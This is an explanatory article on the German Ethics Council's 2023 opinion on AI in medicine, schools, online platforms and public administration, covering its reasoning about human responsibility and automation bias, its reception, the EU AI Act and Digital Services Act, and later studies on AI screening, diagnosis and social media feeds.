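# The German Ethics Council's 2023 recommendations on AI in medicine, schools, online platforms and public administration

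## How the opinion came about, how it judges AI and how it was received

*Mensch und Maschine* ("Humans and Machines") is an opinion on artificial intelligence that the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) published on 20 March 2023. It has almost 300 pages and contains 39 recommendations for four fields: medicine, school education, public communication on online platforms, and public administration. Ten further recommendations apply to all four. The Council chose fields that differed widely in how much they already used AI, but in all of them one side holds much more power than the other. For each field, the Council asks whether handing a task to a machine leaves people more or less able to act for themselves.

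### The Council and the request from parliament

A federal law of 2007 created the Council as an independent panel of 26 experts from the sciences, medicine, law, theology, philosophy and related fields. The President of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, appoints them for four years. Parliament proposes half of the members and the government proposes the other half. No member may sit in a legislature or a government. Under the law, the Council informs the public, works with ethics councils abroad, and writes opinions and recommendations for politicians and legislators. Members who disagree with an opinion may explain their dissent in it. The Council must send every opinion to parliament and the government before publication, but the law does not require either to reply or comply. The Council's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024), contains the full text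 of the law.

The law also describes the Council's subject as research and development "in particular" in the life sciences. Social media feeds and welfare offices are at the edge of that remit. The Council addressed them because Wolfgang Schäuble, then President of the Bundestag, asked it in October 2020 for a multidisciplinary opinion on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines. Parliament had already set up two study commissions, one on AI and one on vocational training in the digital age. According to the Council's project page, *Humans and Machines*, the new opinion was meant to give the political debate a more fundamental basis.

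On 25 February 2021 the Council held a public hearing with four researchers, Ulrike von Luxburg, Matthias Bethge, Tanja Schultz and Stefan Remy, on the state of AI and where it was heading. Inge Molenaar and Ute Schmid advised on AI in schools at a separate closed hearing, according to the acknowledgements in the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023). The Council deliberated for more than two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT late in that period, in November 2022, and the opinion came out four months later. The timing brought the opinion an audience but also dates it. The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2023), the Council's August newsletter, describes generative AI as only one of many forms the Council had considered. Readers in 2026 can expect the opinion to deal mainly with systems that classify, score and recommend, and much less with systems that write or carry out whole projects.

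Judith Simon, professor of ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg, led the working group that drafted the opinion. Her title varies between documents. In its press release, the German Ethics Council (2023) called Simon "Chair of the working group" and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin its Vice-Chair. At the press conference, the Council's chair, Alena Buyx, introduced both as spokespersons of the group (Buyx, 2023, *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*). The annual report clarifies that Simon was spokesperson and Nida-Rümelin her deputy. The group had fifteen other members. Under the Council's rules, a working group only prepares a draft, which the full Council then debates and adopts, so the opinion represents the Council's position rather than Simon's personal views.

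### Authorship, and for whom

The opinion is based on the idea of authorship (*Autorschaft*), a person's capacity to originate their own actions and answer for them. The German Ethics Council's English summary, *Humans and Machines* (2023), uses three words for what can happen to human action when a machine takes over a task: expansion, diminishment and replacement. People choose replacement deliberately, but diminishment often develops without anyone intending it, as people form habits and lose alternatives. Replacement is not necessarily bad, since a machine that takes over one tedious step may leave a person free to do more. The Council judges AI by its effect on authorship and insists on asking whose authorship is affected.

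In an invented example, a city housing office buys software that scores applications for emergency flats by urgency. The official in charge used to read every file in full, but now has more options, clearing the simple files by noon and spending the afternoon on the hard ones. One applicant is sleeping on her sister's sofa, which the form counts as "accommodated", and the software gives her a low score. She has fewer options than before, because she now gets a letter with a place on a waiting list, whereas last year she could have explained her situation in person.

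The test reveals this conflict but does little to settle it. In one of its cross-cutting recommendations, the German Ethics Council demands that widening some people's options must not leave others worse off, especially disadvantaged groups. In the closing paragraph, it asks only that decision-makers consider such divergent effects. Under the first wording, the housing office would have to change the software or drop it, while under the second it could perhaps keep it after writing a careful memo. Simon said at the press conference that the devil is in the details of the technology, the setting and the institution around it. That is fair, but it leaves whoever applies the test to decide how to weigh these effects.

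### Why a person must answer for the decision

The Council reserves authorship of actions for human beings. It argues that acting, in the strict sense, means doing something on purpose and under one's own control. Machines change the world, sometimes in very complex ways, but they have no intentions, so they do not act. Only someone who acts can bear moral responsibility. Holding a machine responsible would require granting it the status of a person, which the Council considers inappropriate now and for the foreseeable future. Responsibility therefore stays with the people behind the system in their different roles and, where applicable, with their institutions.

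The claim about intentions is contestable because it depends on rejecting functionalism, the view that a mental state is fully described by the function it performs. On that view, a computer could in principle have mental states. The German Ethics Council holds instead that reason is bound up with a living body and felt experience. It also cites the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without knowing the language. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and the Council concedes that there is "fierce debate" over whether machines could simulate the components of practical reason. Buyx was blunter in front of the press, saying that the short answer to whether machines could match human intelligence or act with full intention was no.

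The Council's practical rule does not depend on such a strong premise. It is enough that nobody can fire software or call it as a witness, and that an applicant with a grievance needs someone who can reverse the decision. The rule is that any technical process must end with a person who has the power to decide and is both able and obliged to take responsibility for the decision. AI should assist that person, not replace them. When a decision seriously affects people, they must also have access to the grounds for it.

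Automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, threatens this rule in daily use. Most of the software at issue is decision support, which proposes a result while a person formally keeps the decision. The official in the housing office still signs every letter, but after three months of scores that mostly look right, the official stops opening the files at the bottom of the list. The official still has the power to decide and the duty to answer for the decision, but is no longer able to decide because they don't know the cases. The German Ethics Council warns that a support system can gradually become the real decision-maker in this way, even where strict rules confine it to an advisory role. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a person made the decision. The Council's remedies concern the design of the software and the organisation of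 the office that uses it. One suggestion, for public administration, is that officials might have to justify following the system's recommendation rather than departing from it.

Simon gave a second reason for keeping a person in charge. Even if a program puts the probability that someone will commit a crime at 99 per cent, she told the press conference, we can never know whether the person in front of us is the one in a hundred who won't. Her example supports the view that a statistical prediction cannot by itself settle how to treat an individual, but it does not show that people make better forecasts. Probation officers' hunches are also sometimes wrong, usually at a rate nobody has measured, and the Council itself accepts that algorithms can give intuitive judgements a firmer basis.

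### Recommendations and reception

In medicine and schools, the Council supports using AI for tasks where it has been shown to help, but rejects replacing doctors or teachers completely. For online platforms, it calls for stricter transparency rules, data access for researchers and serious consideration of a public alternative. For public administration, it wants binding quality standards, attention to individual cases and effective rights to object.

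Newspaper commentators mostly took up the general thesis about humanity and technology, rather than practical matters such as a housing office's forms. Perlentaucher's *Stichwort Ethikrat*, a collection of extracts from a German press digest, has three reactions from the first week. Andrian Kreye of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* took the opinion's message to be that AI must remain a tool under human control. Björn Hayer, in the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, welcomed the opinion and saw in it the legacy of the Enlightenment. He also cited the media theorist Marshall McLuhan for the idea that technology should extend human action. According to the digest, Hayer credited humans with far more than machines, unlike the columnist Sascha Lobo, whose piece it had summarised the day before. Two days after the opinion was published, an open letter with well-known signatories from the technology industry called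 for a pause of at least six months in the development of more powerful AI, which gave the public another subject to argue about.

Parliament showed more sustained interest. Almost all parliamentary groups asked for a presentation, according to the German Ethics Council. Buyx spoke to the Social Democrats on 28 March and 8 May, the Left on 29 March, the Greens on 27 April and the Christian Democrats on 6 and 20 September. The council lists no talks to the Free Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, or the far-right AfD. Simon briefed the Health Committee on 5 July, and Buyx presented the opinion to a parliamentary commission on information and communication technology in October.

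On 19 September the Council also invited members of parliament to an evening in the Bundestag, with the opinion as the main item. The Council's account, *Parliamentary Evening (2023)*, describes a stimulating discussion and quotes Buyx as pleased by the members' great interest. It also mentions questions about prenatal diagnostics and about tolerance in a democracy, but records no commitments to act.

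The government's response is less clear. In 2023 it communicated with the Council mostly through advisory bodies and conferences. On 7 November the Federal Ministry of Education and Research published an AI action plan with eleven fields for action and investment of 1.6 billion euros. The plan aims to promote AI in health care and education, which overlap with two of the Council's four fields. The Council lists the plan in its chronicle of the year but does not claim any part in it.

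Buyx was more confident in the January 2024 issue of the Council's newsletter (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Infobrief*, 2024), where she wrote that the opinion had had a great effect and was still in strong demand. The demand is well documented. Besides the meetings in parliament, the French and British ethics councils discussed the opinion in London in September 2023, the Austrian and Swiss councils took up its themes in Vienna in October, and more than 1,000 people watched the Council's online event on AI in the classroom in December. Evidence of an effect on policy would be, for instance, a clause of a law that a ministry or committee traced back to one of the recommendations, but no such clause is linked to any of these meetings. The opinion was therefore widely heard among politicians, but it remains unproven whether they acted on it.

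### The AI Act and Simon's later positions

Binding rules came from the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when the Council published its opinion. The Council had deliberately not examined the legal landscape. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the Act on 9 December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, such as certain forms of behavioural manipulation and social scoring. High-risk systems, including many in medicine, education, welfare and policing, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Systems such as chatbots are subject to lighter transparency duties, and most other software has few or no obligations.

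The prohibitions took effect in February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duty closest to the Council's rule is among those delayed. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. That passage was already in the European Commission's draft of April 2021, so it did not originate with the Council's 2023 opinion.

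In June 2026 Simon joined the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the European Commission on enforcing the Act, according to the University of Hamburg. By then she had also become a vice-chair of the Ethics Council. *Denken bleibt Pflicht* ("Thinking Remains Compulsory"; Sommer, 2025) introduces her in that role for an interview on why universities should not focus too much on efficiency.

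That same June she led the Council's work on an opinion about children in the digital world, again at the request of a Bundestag President, this time Julia Klöckner. The Council advised against new statutory age limits for social media (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Infobrief*, 2026). It called instead for stronger duties on providers and more attention to the risks that generative AI poses to children.

Her interviews of September 2026 concern a kind of AI that the 2023 text barely covers. She told the broadcaster Deutschlandfunk that slowing down AI development is not enough. She told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that companies must be liable for what they delegate to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. This second demand applies the Council's 2023 premise about moral responsibility to liability for damages. Because an agent cannot answer for what it does, the company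 that set it to work has to.

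## Medicine and schools

Doctors and teachers already delegate single tasks to software, and in a few places software does the whole job. The Council therefore assesses AI in both professions by the same measure, how much of a professional's work a system takes over. The more a system takes over, the more evidence and supervision the Council wants.

| Replacement | What the software takes over | Example in medicine | Example in schools |
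|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One step | Marking suspicious spots on a mammogram | Practising vocabulary or written subtraction |
| Medium | Several connected steps | Scans, biopsy and surgery for prostate cancer | Teaching complex material in part of a lesson |
| Broad | The whole relationship | A therapy chatbot with no therapist | A tutoring system in place of a teacher |

The boundaries between these degrees are not sharp. The Deutscher Ethikrat describes an algorithm that calculates a patient's risk of dying during an operation, so that the anaesthetist can react early. A later version might adjust the anaesthetic by itself, leaving the anaesthetist mostly the conversations before and after surgery.

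The same app can also replace very little of a therapist's work or all of it, depending on how it is used. If a therapist asks a patient to practise relaxation exercises with an app between sessions, the app replaces little more than a worksheet. Someone who downloads the same app and never sees a therapist relies on it for their entire therapy. A regulator who looks only at the software will miss this difference, and the Council wants certifiers to consider whether patients will use a product inside or outside an established relationship with a doctor.

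### Prostate cancer and therapy chatbots

Prostate cancer, with about 68,600 new cases a year in Germany, is the Council's main example of medium replacement. Doctors take a detailed MRI scan, neural networks outline suspicious areas, and software lays the scan over live ultrasound images while a doctor takes tissue samples. According to the Council, this targeted biopsy raised the detection of cancers that need treatment from about 50 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The figure covers the whole method, including the better scans, so it does not show how much AI contributed. Software can also help to choose a treatment by testing the options on a "digital twin", a computer model of the patient.

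Surgical robots fit the scale less well. More than 140 German hospitals use the Da Vinci system, in which a surgeon steers robotic arms from a monitor. The system is a more precise instrument, but the surgeon still operates. The Council also describes AI-controlled robots that find the edges of a tumour and move through tissue on their own. These would replace the surgeon in those tasks, but the Council doesn't name any such machine.

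Therapy chatbots are the clearest case of broad replacement. Most offer a form of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They ask about symptoms, suggest exercises and check in regularly. They may reach people who live far from a therapist or are too ashamed to see one, and the Council cites research that people disclose more to a machine. Supporters argue that a chatbot is better than nothing for people with mild problems in places where no therapy slots are available.

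The Council is concerned that most of these chatbots only advise suicidal users to call a crisis line, without connecting them to an emergency service. Many have had no quality control, and it is often unclear what happens to users' data. Some users may believe that a human therapist is typing the replies. More fundamentally, the Council worries that people may come to depend on the app, and that therapy often works only because the client trusts the therapist. It admits that there was little research on these concerns.

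Oddly, none of the nine medical recommendations mentions chatbots. The general rules on testing and privacy apply to chatbots, but the Council does not propose the obvious specific safeguard, a duty to connect suicidal users with human help.

### The nine medical recommendations

Three of the recommendations concern the stage before a product reaches patients. Developers should work closely with regulators and medical societies to find weaknesses early. Their training and test data should reflect the patients, including their age, sex, ethnic factors and other illnesses, and developers should document this. Health data need strong protection, but the Council also criticizes outdated restrictions. Until June 2022, for instance, a Bavarian law prevented hospitals from letting patient data leave the building.

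The Council also recommends that medical AI systems display results in a way that prompts doctors to check their plausibility, to counter automation bias. It describes a radiology device that detects bleeding in the brain and displays only "yes" or "no", so a doctor cannot tell whether a result is nearly certain or close to a guess. The Council would prefer the device to show a probability, the location of the bleeding and possible causes. It still considers the device useful as a second opinion.

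The German Ethics Council accepts that doctors use plenty of equipment whose inner workings they understand only roughly. But it says a system that proposes decisions seriously affecting survival or quality of life should be used for that purpose only if its basic workings can be explained. If "basic" meant reconstructing how a neural network reached every result, the rule would exclude some of the cancer tools that the Council praises.

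The Council recommends that medical schools quickly teach students to use AI that has proved superior, and that clinicians learn to interpret its results. It also warns of deskilling, the loss of knowledge or practical skill because a machine does the task. Deskilling makes automation bias worse, because a radiologist who rarely reads scans unaided has less experience to help catch the software's mistakes. The Council proposes targeted further training as a remedy, but does not say how often doctors should practise without AI or who would pay for the hours.

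The remaining three recommendations are in tension with each other. AI that careful studies have shown to be better than conventional treatment must be available to all relevant patient groups. As machines take over more of the work, patients need more explanation and support, and AI must not lead to staff cuts or devalue conversation between doctor and patient. Finally, AI must not fully replace doctors, even where there is a shortage.

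### When the software does better

In 2023 the evidence for AI in breast screening was promising but limited. The Council cited international studies in which AI reduced false positives, and named a commercial program, Transpara, that scores mammograms by how suspicious they look. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a large Swedish trial that compared use of the program with the usual practice of having two radiologists read every scan.

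The researchers randomly assigned 53,043 of 105,915 women to screening with AI, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports. The AI software, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan with a score up to 9, and two read each scan with a 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. A radiologist therefore saw every scan, and the software replaced the second reader for most women.

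Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so false alarms did not increase (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found in the AI group, against 1.76 in the other group, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI screening was no worse on this measure, and it did.

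The Council requires "superiority" before all patients must be given access, but it doesn't name a measure. If the measure is detection, the duty probably applies here, since the software found more cancers without more false alarms. A stricter reader could ask for fewer late cancers or fewer deaths. Health insurers and doctors could therefore each pick the measure that suits them.

The trial's results are hard to reconcile with the rule against staff cuts, though not with the ban on replacing doctors. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that Germany's screening programme requires two independent radiologists and that screening programmes are short of radiologists. The Swedish researchers consider the case for AI especially strong where staff are scarce, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening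 results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. A clinic that adopts the method could use the saved hours for patients, as the Council hopes, or leave the next vacancy unfilled. The recommendation forbids leaving the post empty, even if the clinic finds more cancers than before.

Microsoft's diagnostic study of October 2026 gives a stronger reason to question the ban itself. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs a panel of several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, argue about them, and weigh the value of each further test against its cost. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time. Doctors were right 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and internet search and 22 per cent without, according to Park Jeong-min (박정민, 2026) in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"). On American emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent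 and doctors 47 per cent.

These gaps are large, but the comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage. Park also reports that the doctors were generalists, whereas hospitals usually send such cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the cases were simulated and that the study did not establish whether patients fared better. A study with real patients at a Boston hospital is meant to look at clinical use.

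Even so, the results make the Council's plausibility check harder to defend in its simple form. Suppose a generalist with textbooks reviews the system's answers to a hundred cases as hard as these. If the generalist always prefers their own diagnosis, about 36 patients get the right one, compared with 83 if the system's answers stand. The check helps only if the doctor can spot the 17 wrong answers without overturning many of the right ones. Doctors may be able to do this because, as the Council notes, AI and people tend to make different mistakes. But spotting the system's errors is a separate skill from diagnosing, and these scores do not measure it.

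### Why keep a doctor?

The Council gives two reasons for its ban. The first is that full replacement would endanger patients' well-being. This is partly a prediction about results, so good enough trials could overturn it. The second, which does not depend on diagnostic scores, is that patients in complex situations need a personal counterpart, a human being who faces them and is responsible for planning, providing and overseeing their treatment.

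Some of the Council's supporting claims are less accurate now than they were in 2023. It wrote that even advanced AI could not take account of a patient's whole situation, including earlier illnesses, interests and values. Software that asks questions and chooses tests can now take account of at least some of these things. If the ban depended on what machines cannot do, the case for it would weaken with each new model.

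Council member Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl gave the ban a firmer basis in written evidence to the Bundestag's subcommittee on global health on 11 March 2024. Lob-Hüdepohl (2024) argued in *Ethik und Datenschutz im Kontext von KI und Digital Health* that if AI replaced the person altogether, the AI itself would be responsible for its use. He ruled this out in principle, on the Council's premise that only humans can bear moral responsibility. On this argument, the ban would hold even if the software never made a mistake.

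However, a hospital director or manufacturer could answer for a system that treats patients without a doctor, and the Council itself allows for institutional responsibility. The need for someone to answer therefore does not prove that a doctor must be present. The case for a doctor depends on the Council's other point, that patients want to be seen as people, ask questions and have someone help them decide. This is a good reason to keep a doctor, even one who is not the best diagnostician. It also makes the access duty and the ban compatible, because the software can supply the diagnosis while the doctor discusses it with the patient and takes charge of what follows.

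The ban on fully replacing doctors with AI is least convincing where no doctor is available. The Council says that staff shortages cannot justify full replacement, but it seriously compares treatment by software with no treatment at all only in the case of therapy chatbots. The ban stops hospital managers from using a shortage as an excuse to make it permanent, but it offers little to someone who has waited months for an appointment.

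There is clearer evidence that the medical profession influenced the opinion than that the opinion influenced doctors. The Council quotes a 2021 statement by the German Medical Association's central ethics committee when it calls for testing, certification and audits, and cites it again on the benefits of AI throughout cancer treatment. Lob-Hüdepohl presented the three degrees of replacement to parliament, along with the warnings about deskilling and automation bias. He also asked for binding international rules and warned that insurers might use data from fitness trackers to favour low-risk customers. He spoke as a member of the Council, so his evidence shows how it promoted its ideas but not whether doctors accepted them.

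### Tutoring systems and the eleven school recommendations

German schools used little AI in 2023, so the Council's chapter on them is more about possible future uses. Its example of narrow replacement is Subkraki, a program that teaches written subtraction in primary school. When a child makes a mistake, the program identifies the type of error and explains the steps using a similar sum. The child then corrects the original answer alone. Ute Schmid, one of the two experts who had advised the Council on schools, helped develop Subkraki.

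Subkraki is a simple intelligent tutoring system. Such systems usually have four parts. One holds the subject matter and can solve the exercises, and another records what the pupil knows and gets wrong. A third compares the two and selects a hint or the next task, and the fourth communicates with the pupil. Together they do much of what a teacher does in a lesson, so the larger systems can reach medium or even broad replacement of the teacher's work. AutoTutor, from the University of Memphis, goes furthest among the Council's examples. It converses with learners and adapts to signs of emotion in their dialogue, face and posture.

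Developers have increasingly moved towards systems that support teachers. Snappet, which began as a Dutch parents' initiative in 2012, sets primary pupils individual exercises and sends the results to the teacher, who can use them to plan lessons. The Deutscher Ethikrat cites a study at 79 primary schools in which pupils using Snappet scored higher on a standardised test after five months and were more motivated to learn for its own sake. This is useful evidence for narrow replacement, but the Council also says that research should look beyond grades and factual recall, because software built around small tasks and quick rewards might leave pupils less willing to attempt hard problems. Five months may be too short to detect such an effect.

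The council makes eleven recommendations for schools. It begins by stating that digitalisation is not an end in itself and that schools should use AI as one element in the relationship between teacher and pupil. Schools should weigh the benefits and risks of each use, protect privacy and autonomy, and use AI where it helps children to take part. For example, a child with a chronic illness can attend through a small robot at their desk that raises its hand and lets them whisper with classmates.

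The Council considers tools less problematic when they replace only one element of teaching and demonstrably improve skills or social contact. The more teaching a tool replaces, the stricter its evaluation should be. The Council calls for standardised certification, with transparent criteria for successful learning, so that individual schools need not judge the products alone. Here it supports permanent digital education centres shared by the federal states, as proposed by the scientific commission that advises Germany's education ministers. It also wants developers to involve authorities, educational societies and future users, and calls for more research and testing in ordinary classrooms.

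This recommendation goes further than the AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to software that assesses learning outcomes, but none of them requires a company to prove that pupils learn more.

The Council also wants teachers trained to use AI well and to avoid deskilling and a narrower style of teaching. Pupils and parents need digital skills too. AI tools should be available for private study, which could help families who cannot afford a tutor. Strict privacy rules should protect pupils' data but allow responsible uses in the public interest.

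Finally, AI must not fully replace teachers. The wording closely follows the medical ban, including the personal counterpart and the refusal to accept staff shortages as an excuse, but the reason is different. Fully replacing doctors would endanger patients, whereas fully replacing teachers would contradict the Council's idea of education. The Council thinks school should form people who can judge for themselves and take responsibility, which they learn partly by dealing with others. Better test scores could not refute this argument, because its premise is that scores don't measure the whole of education. At Buyx's press conference, Nida-Rümelin said software may replace teachers for vocabulary or arithmetic, as long as it does not damage the personal relationship.

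The scale measures how much of the teacher's work a machine takes over, so it does not capture pupils handing over their own work, which ChatGPT made easy. A pupil who has a chatbot write an essay may learn very little. The Council mentions the problem of homework, but explains in a footnote that it had finished its substantive work when ChatGPT appeared. None of the eleven recommendations deals directly with this problem.

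### Watching pupils' attention and emotions

The Council's members disagreed about classroom monitoring. Some Chinese schools use cameras, microphones and wearable devices to collect data on pupils, including their heart rate, facial expressions and social behaviour. Supporters say such systems help teachers watch the whole class at once. The systems can also reveal a teacher's habits, such as unintended bias against some pupils.

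The first objection is that these systems may be inaccurate. Many assume that there are six basic emotions, the same everywhere, and that software can read them from a face. Researchers dispute this, and a frown may mean concentration as easily as confusion. Even with a perfectly accurate system, children may become more guarded if they know that a camera is recording their reactions, and it is hard for them to refuse to be recorded.

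All Council members were sceptical of audio and video monitoring in general, and considered the analysis of attention and emotions with current technology unjustifiable. They disagreed about its future use. Some would allow it if research proved that it improved learning and if the effects on privacy and autonomy were acceptable. Others considered the effects on privacy, autonomy and justice unacceptable in any case, and wanted a ban. The recommendation does not give the number of members who held each view.

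Better sensors would not settle this dispute, because the two groups disagree about what the harm is. The first group sees a harm that good design might reduce and better learning might outweigh. The second group's position makes most sense if constant observation is itself the harm. The rest of the chapter reflects this split inconsistently. In one passage the German Ethics Council refuses to rule out useful future systems, and in another it rejects such invasive data collection outright as incompatible with its idea of education. In the German text, the second group wants to ban both attention monitoring and emotion recognition, but the recommendation as translated in the Council's English summary mentions only attention monitoring.

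The EU has since largely adopted a ban. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. There is no exception for improving learning, so meeting the first group's conditions would not make such a system lawful. Attention is less clearly covered, because the Act's preamble lists emotions such as anger, shame and amusement but not attention. However, the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat the use of emotion recognition to infer pupils' attention or interest as prohibited. Software that only tracks where a pupil is looking during an online exam may remain legal.

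The prohibition also affects AutoTutor, a tutoring system that the Council had described favourably. A German school could still use it for conversations about physics, but would have to switch off any function that reads emotions from pupils' faces.

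## Online platforms and public opinion

The Council directs its ten recommendations on platforms at lawmakers and companies because software does almost all the selecting and ordering of what each social media user sees, and no editor checks the result before it appears. In a clinic or classroom, by contrast, the Council can insist that a person stays in charge.

### From advertising to angry posts

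The German Ethics Council starts with how platforms earn money. Advertisers pay to reach likely customers, so a platform earns most when it knows its users well and they stay for a long time. It therefore builds profiles of them from data on their background, interests, contacts and habits. Recommender software compares each profile with those of similar people and predicts which posts will keep the user on the platform. Posts that shock or enrage people are good at keeping them there, so these posts spread further than calm ones, and so do false news and hate speech. People end up with worse information, and anyone who wants an audience learns to sound angrier.

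The Council's best evidence for that last step comes from Facebook. In 2018 the company began to favour posts that attracted many comments, shares and reactions, which it said would bring people closer together. According to internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, political parties noticed that attacks on opponents now reached more people than factual posts. One Polish party's team estimated that it had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative ones to keep its reach. These are the parties' own estimates, but they had little to gain from admitting that their posts had become more negative.

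The Council is much less sure about the wider effects. The evidence is mixed on filter bubbles, feeds that narrow to what users already like. One study found that Facebook ranked news lower when it came from friends with different politics, but another found hardly any personalisation in Google results about parties before Germany's 2017 election. It is also unclear whether belief in conspiracy theories has grown. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed it could tailor political messages to voters' personalities, a form of microtargeting. Nobody has clearly shown that this worked, and the Council suspects that the firm exaggerated.

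The Council wants decisive action against filter bubbles before the evidence is complete, because democracy depends on informed voters. This is a good argument for giving researchers more data, but a weaker one for restricting what people may say or see. The Council also mentions a rival explanation, that platforms divide people by constantly showing them the other side at its worst. In that case, the problem would be the kind of contact people have with their opponents rather than a lack of contact.

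### Experiments with the feed

Two later field experiments on X, formerly Twitter, test parts of this account. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, studied 1,256 American users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, then moved them down in some feeds and up in others. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this with roughly three years of change in American attitudes.

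For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on several issues became more conservative, but their hostility to the other party did not change significantly. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on opinions. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm having led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

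The browser experiment supports the claim that hostile posts make people more hostile, but it doesn't show that X's normal ranking has this effect. The seven-week experiment found no sign that it does. Ranking can apparently shift opinions without making people angrier at each other, and the Council gives this possibility less attention. Both experiments concern one platform in a two-party country, so the results may not hold for Germany.

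### When platforms delete too much

Platforms create the opposite danger when they moderate content by deleting, blocking or restricting posts. Human moderators often have only seconds to decide whether a post is an insult, satire or a criticism that quotes an insult. Software can spare them from seeing a killing, but it often misses irony.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act required platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Critics objected that companies risked penalties for leaving such posts up, but not for deleting lawful ones, so deletion was the safe choice in any doubtful case. The Council considers this "overblocking" plausible but hard to prove, because researchers would need the deleted posts and have to interpret each one in context. It also warns that too little moderation can silence people, because some users stop posting for fear of abuse.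 Facebook's own staff estimated that their software caught only a low single-digit percentage of hate speech.

In May 2024 Germany's Digital Services Act (*Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz*) replaced almost all of the Network Enforcement Act and made the Federal Network Agency the main national supervisor. The substantive rules now come from the EU's own Digital Services Act (DSA), which has no general 24-hour deadline and requires platforms to give reasons for removing a post and let users appeal.

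None of the Council's ten recommendations includes a right to appeal, although it is the most direct remedy for a wrongly deleted post. Such a right also needs to be enforced. EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports the European Commission's view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. In November 2026 Meta accepted binding commitments. Users who appeal will get a text box to explain their case and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Easier reporting may lead to more deletions, which makes better appeals more important.

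### Disclosure and outside checks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) was already law when the Council published its opinion in March 2023, but the largest platforms did not have to comply with it until August 2023.

| Proposal | Already law in March 2023 | Added later | No counterpart in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and research access | DSA duties on risk reports, audits and data | Detailed rules on non-public data | None of the main demands |
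| Profiling and data trading | DSA limits on adverts using sensitive data or profiling children | EU rules on political adverts | Data-trading law aimed at protecting public debate |
| User choice | One feed without profiling on the largest platforms | Nothing comparable | Opposing views on request; prompts before sharing |
| Media pluralism | German ban on unfair discrimination against journalism | EU safeguards for media content | General duties of neutrality and objectivity |
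| Public platform | Nothing | Small related projects | The platform itself |

The German Ethics Council wants the law to specify what platforms must disclose about curation and moderation. It says outsiders should be able to check how platforms make decisions, what criteria they use, and whether a person or software decides. It considers voluntary reviews by company-appointed bodies insufficient. Independent researchers should get relevant data, and companies should not be able to refuse simply by citing trade secrets. The amount of disclosure should vary with the context, to protect privacy, security and legitimate secrets. The Council considers the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) a start but says it does not go far enough.

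According to Peers (2026), the EU's Digital Services Act requires services that 10 per cent of the EU population use each month to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and civic debate. They must also undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers data. Fines for breaches can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine, so the Act's strictest rules now cover a kind of chatbot that the Council barely considered.

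Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe platforms' risk reports and audits as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, built an AI tool to search the documents. Reporting a risk also does not guarantee that a company will fix it. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk reports.

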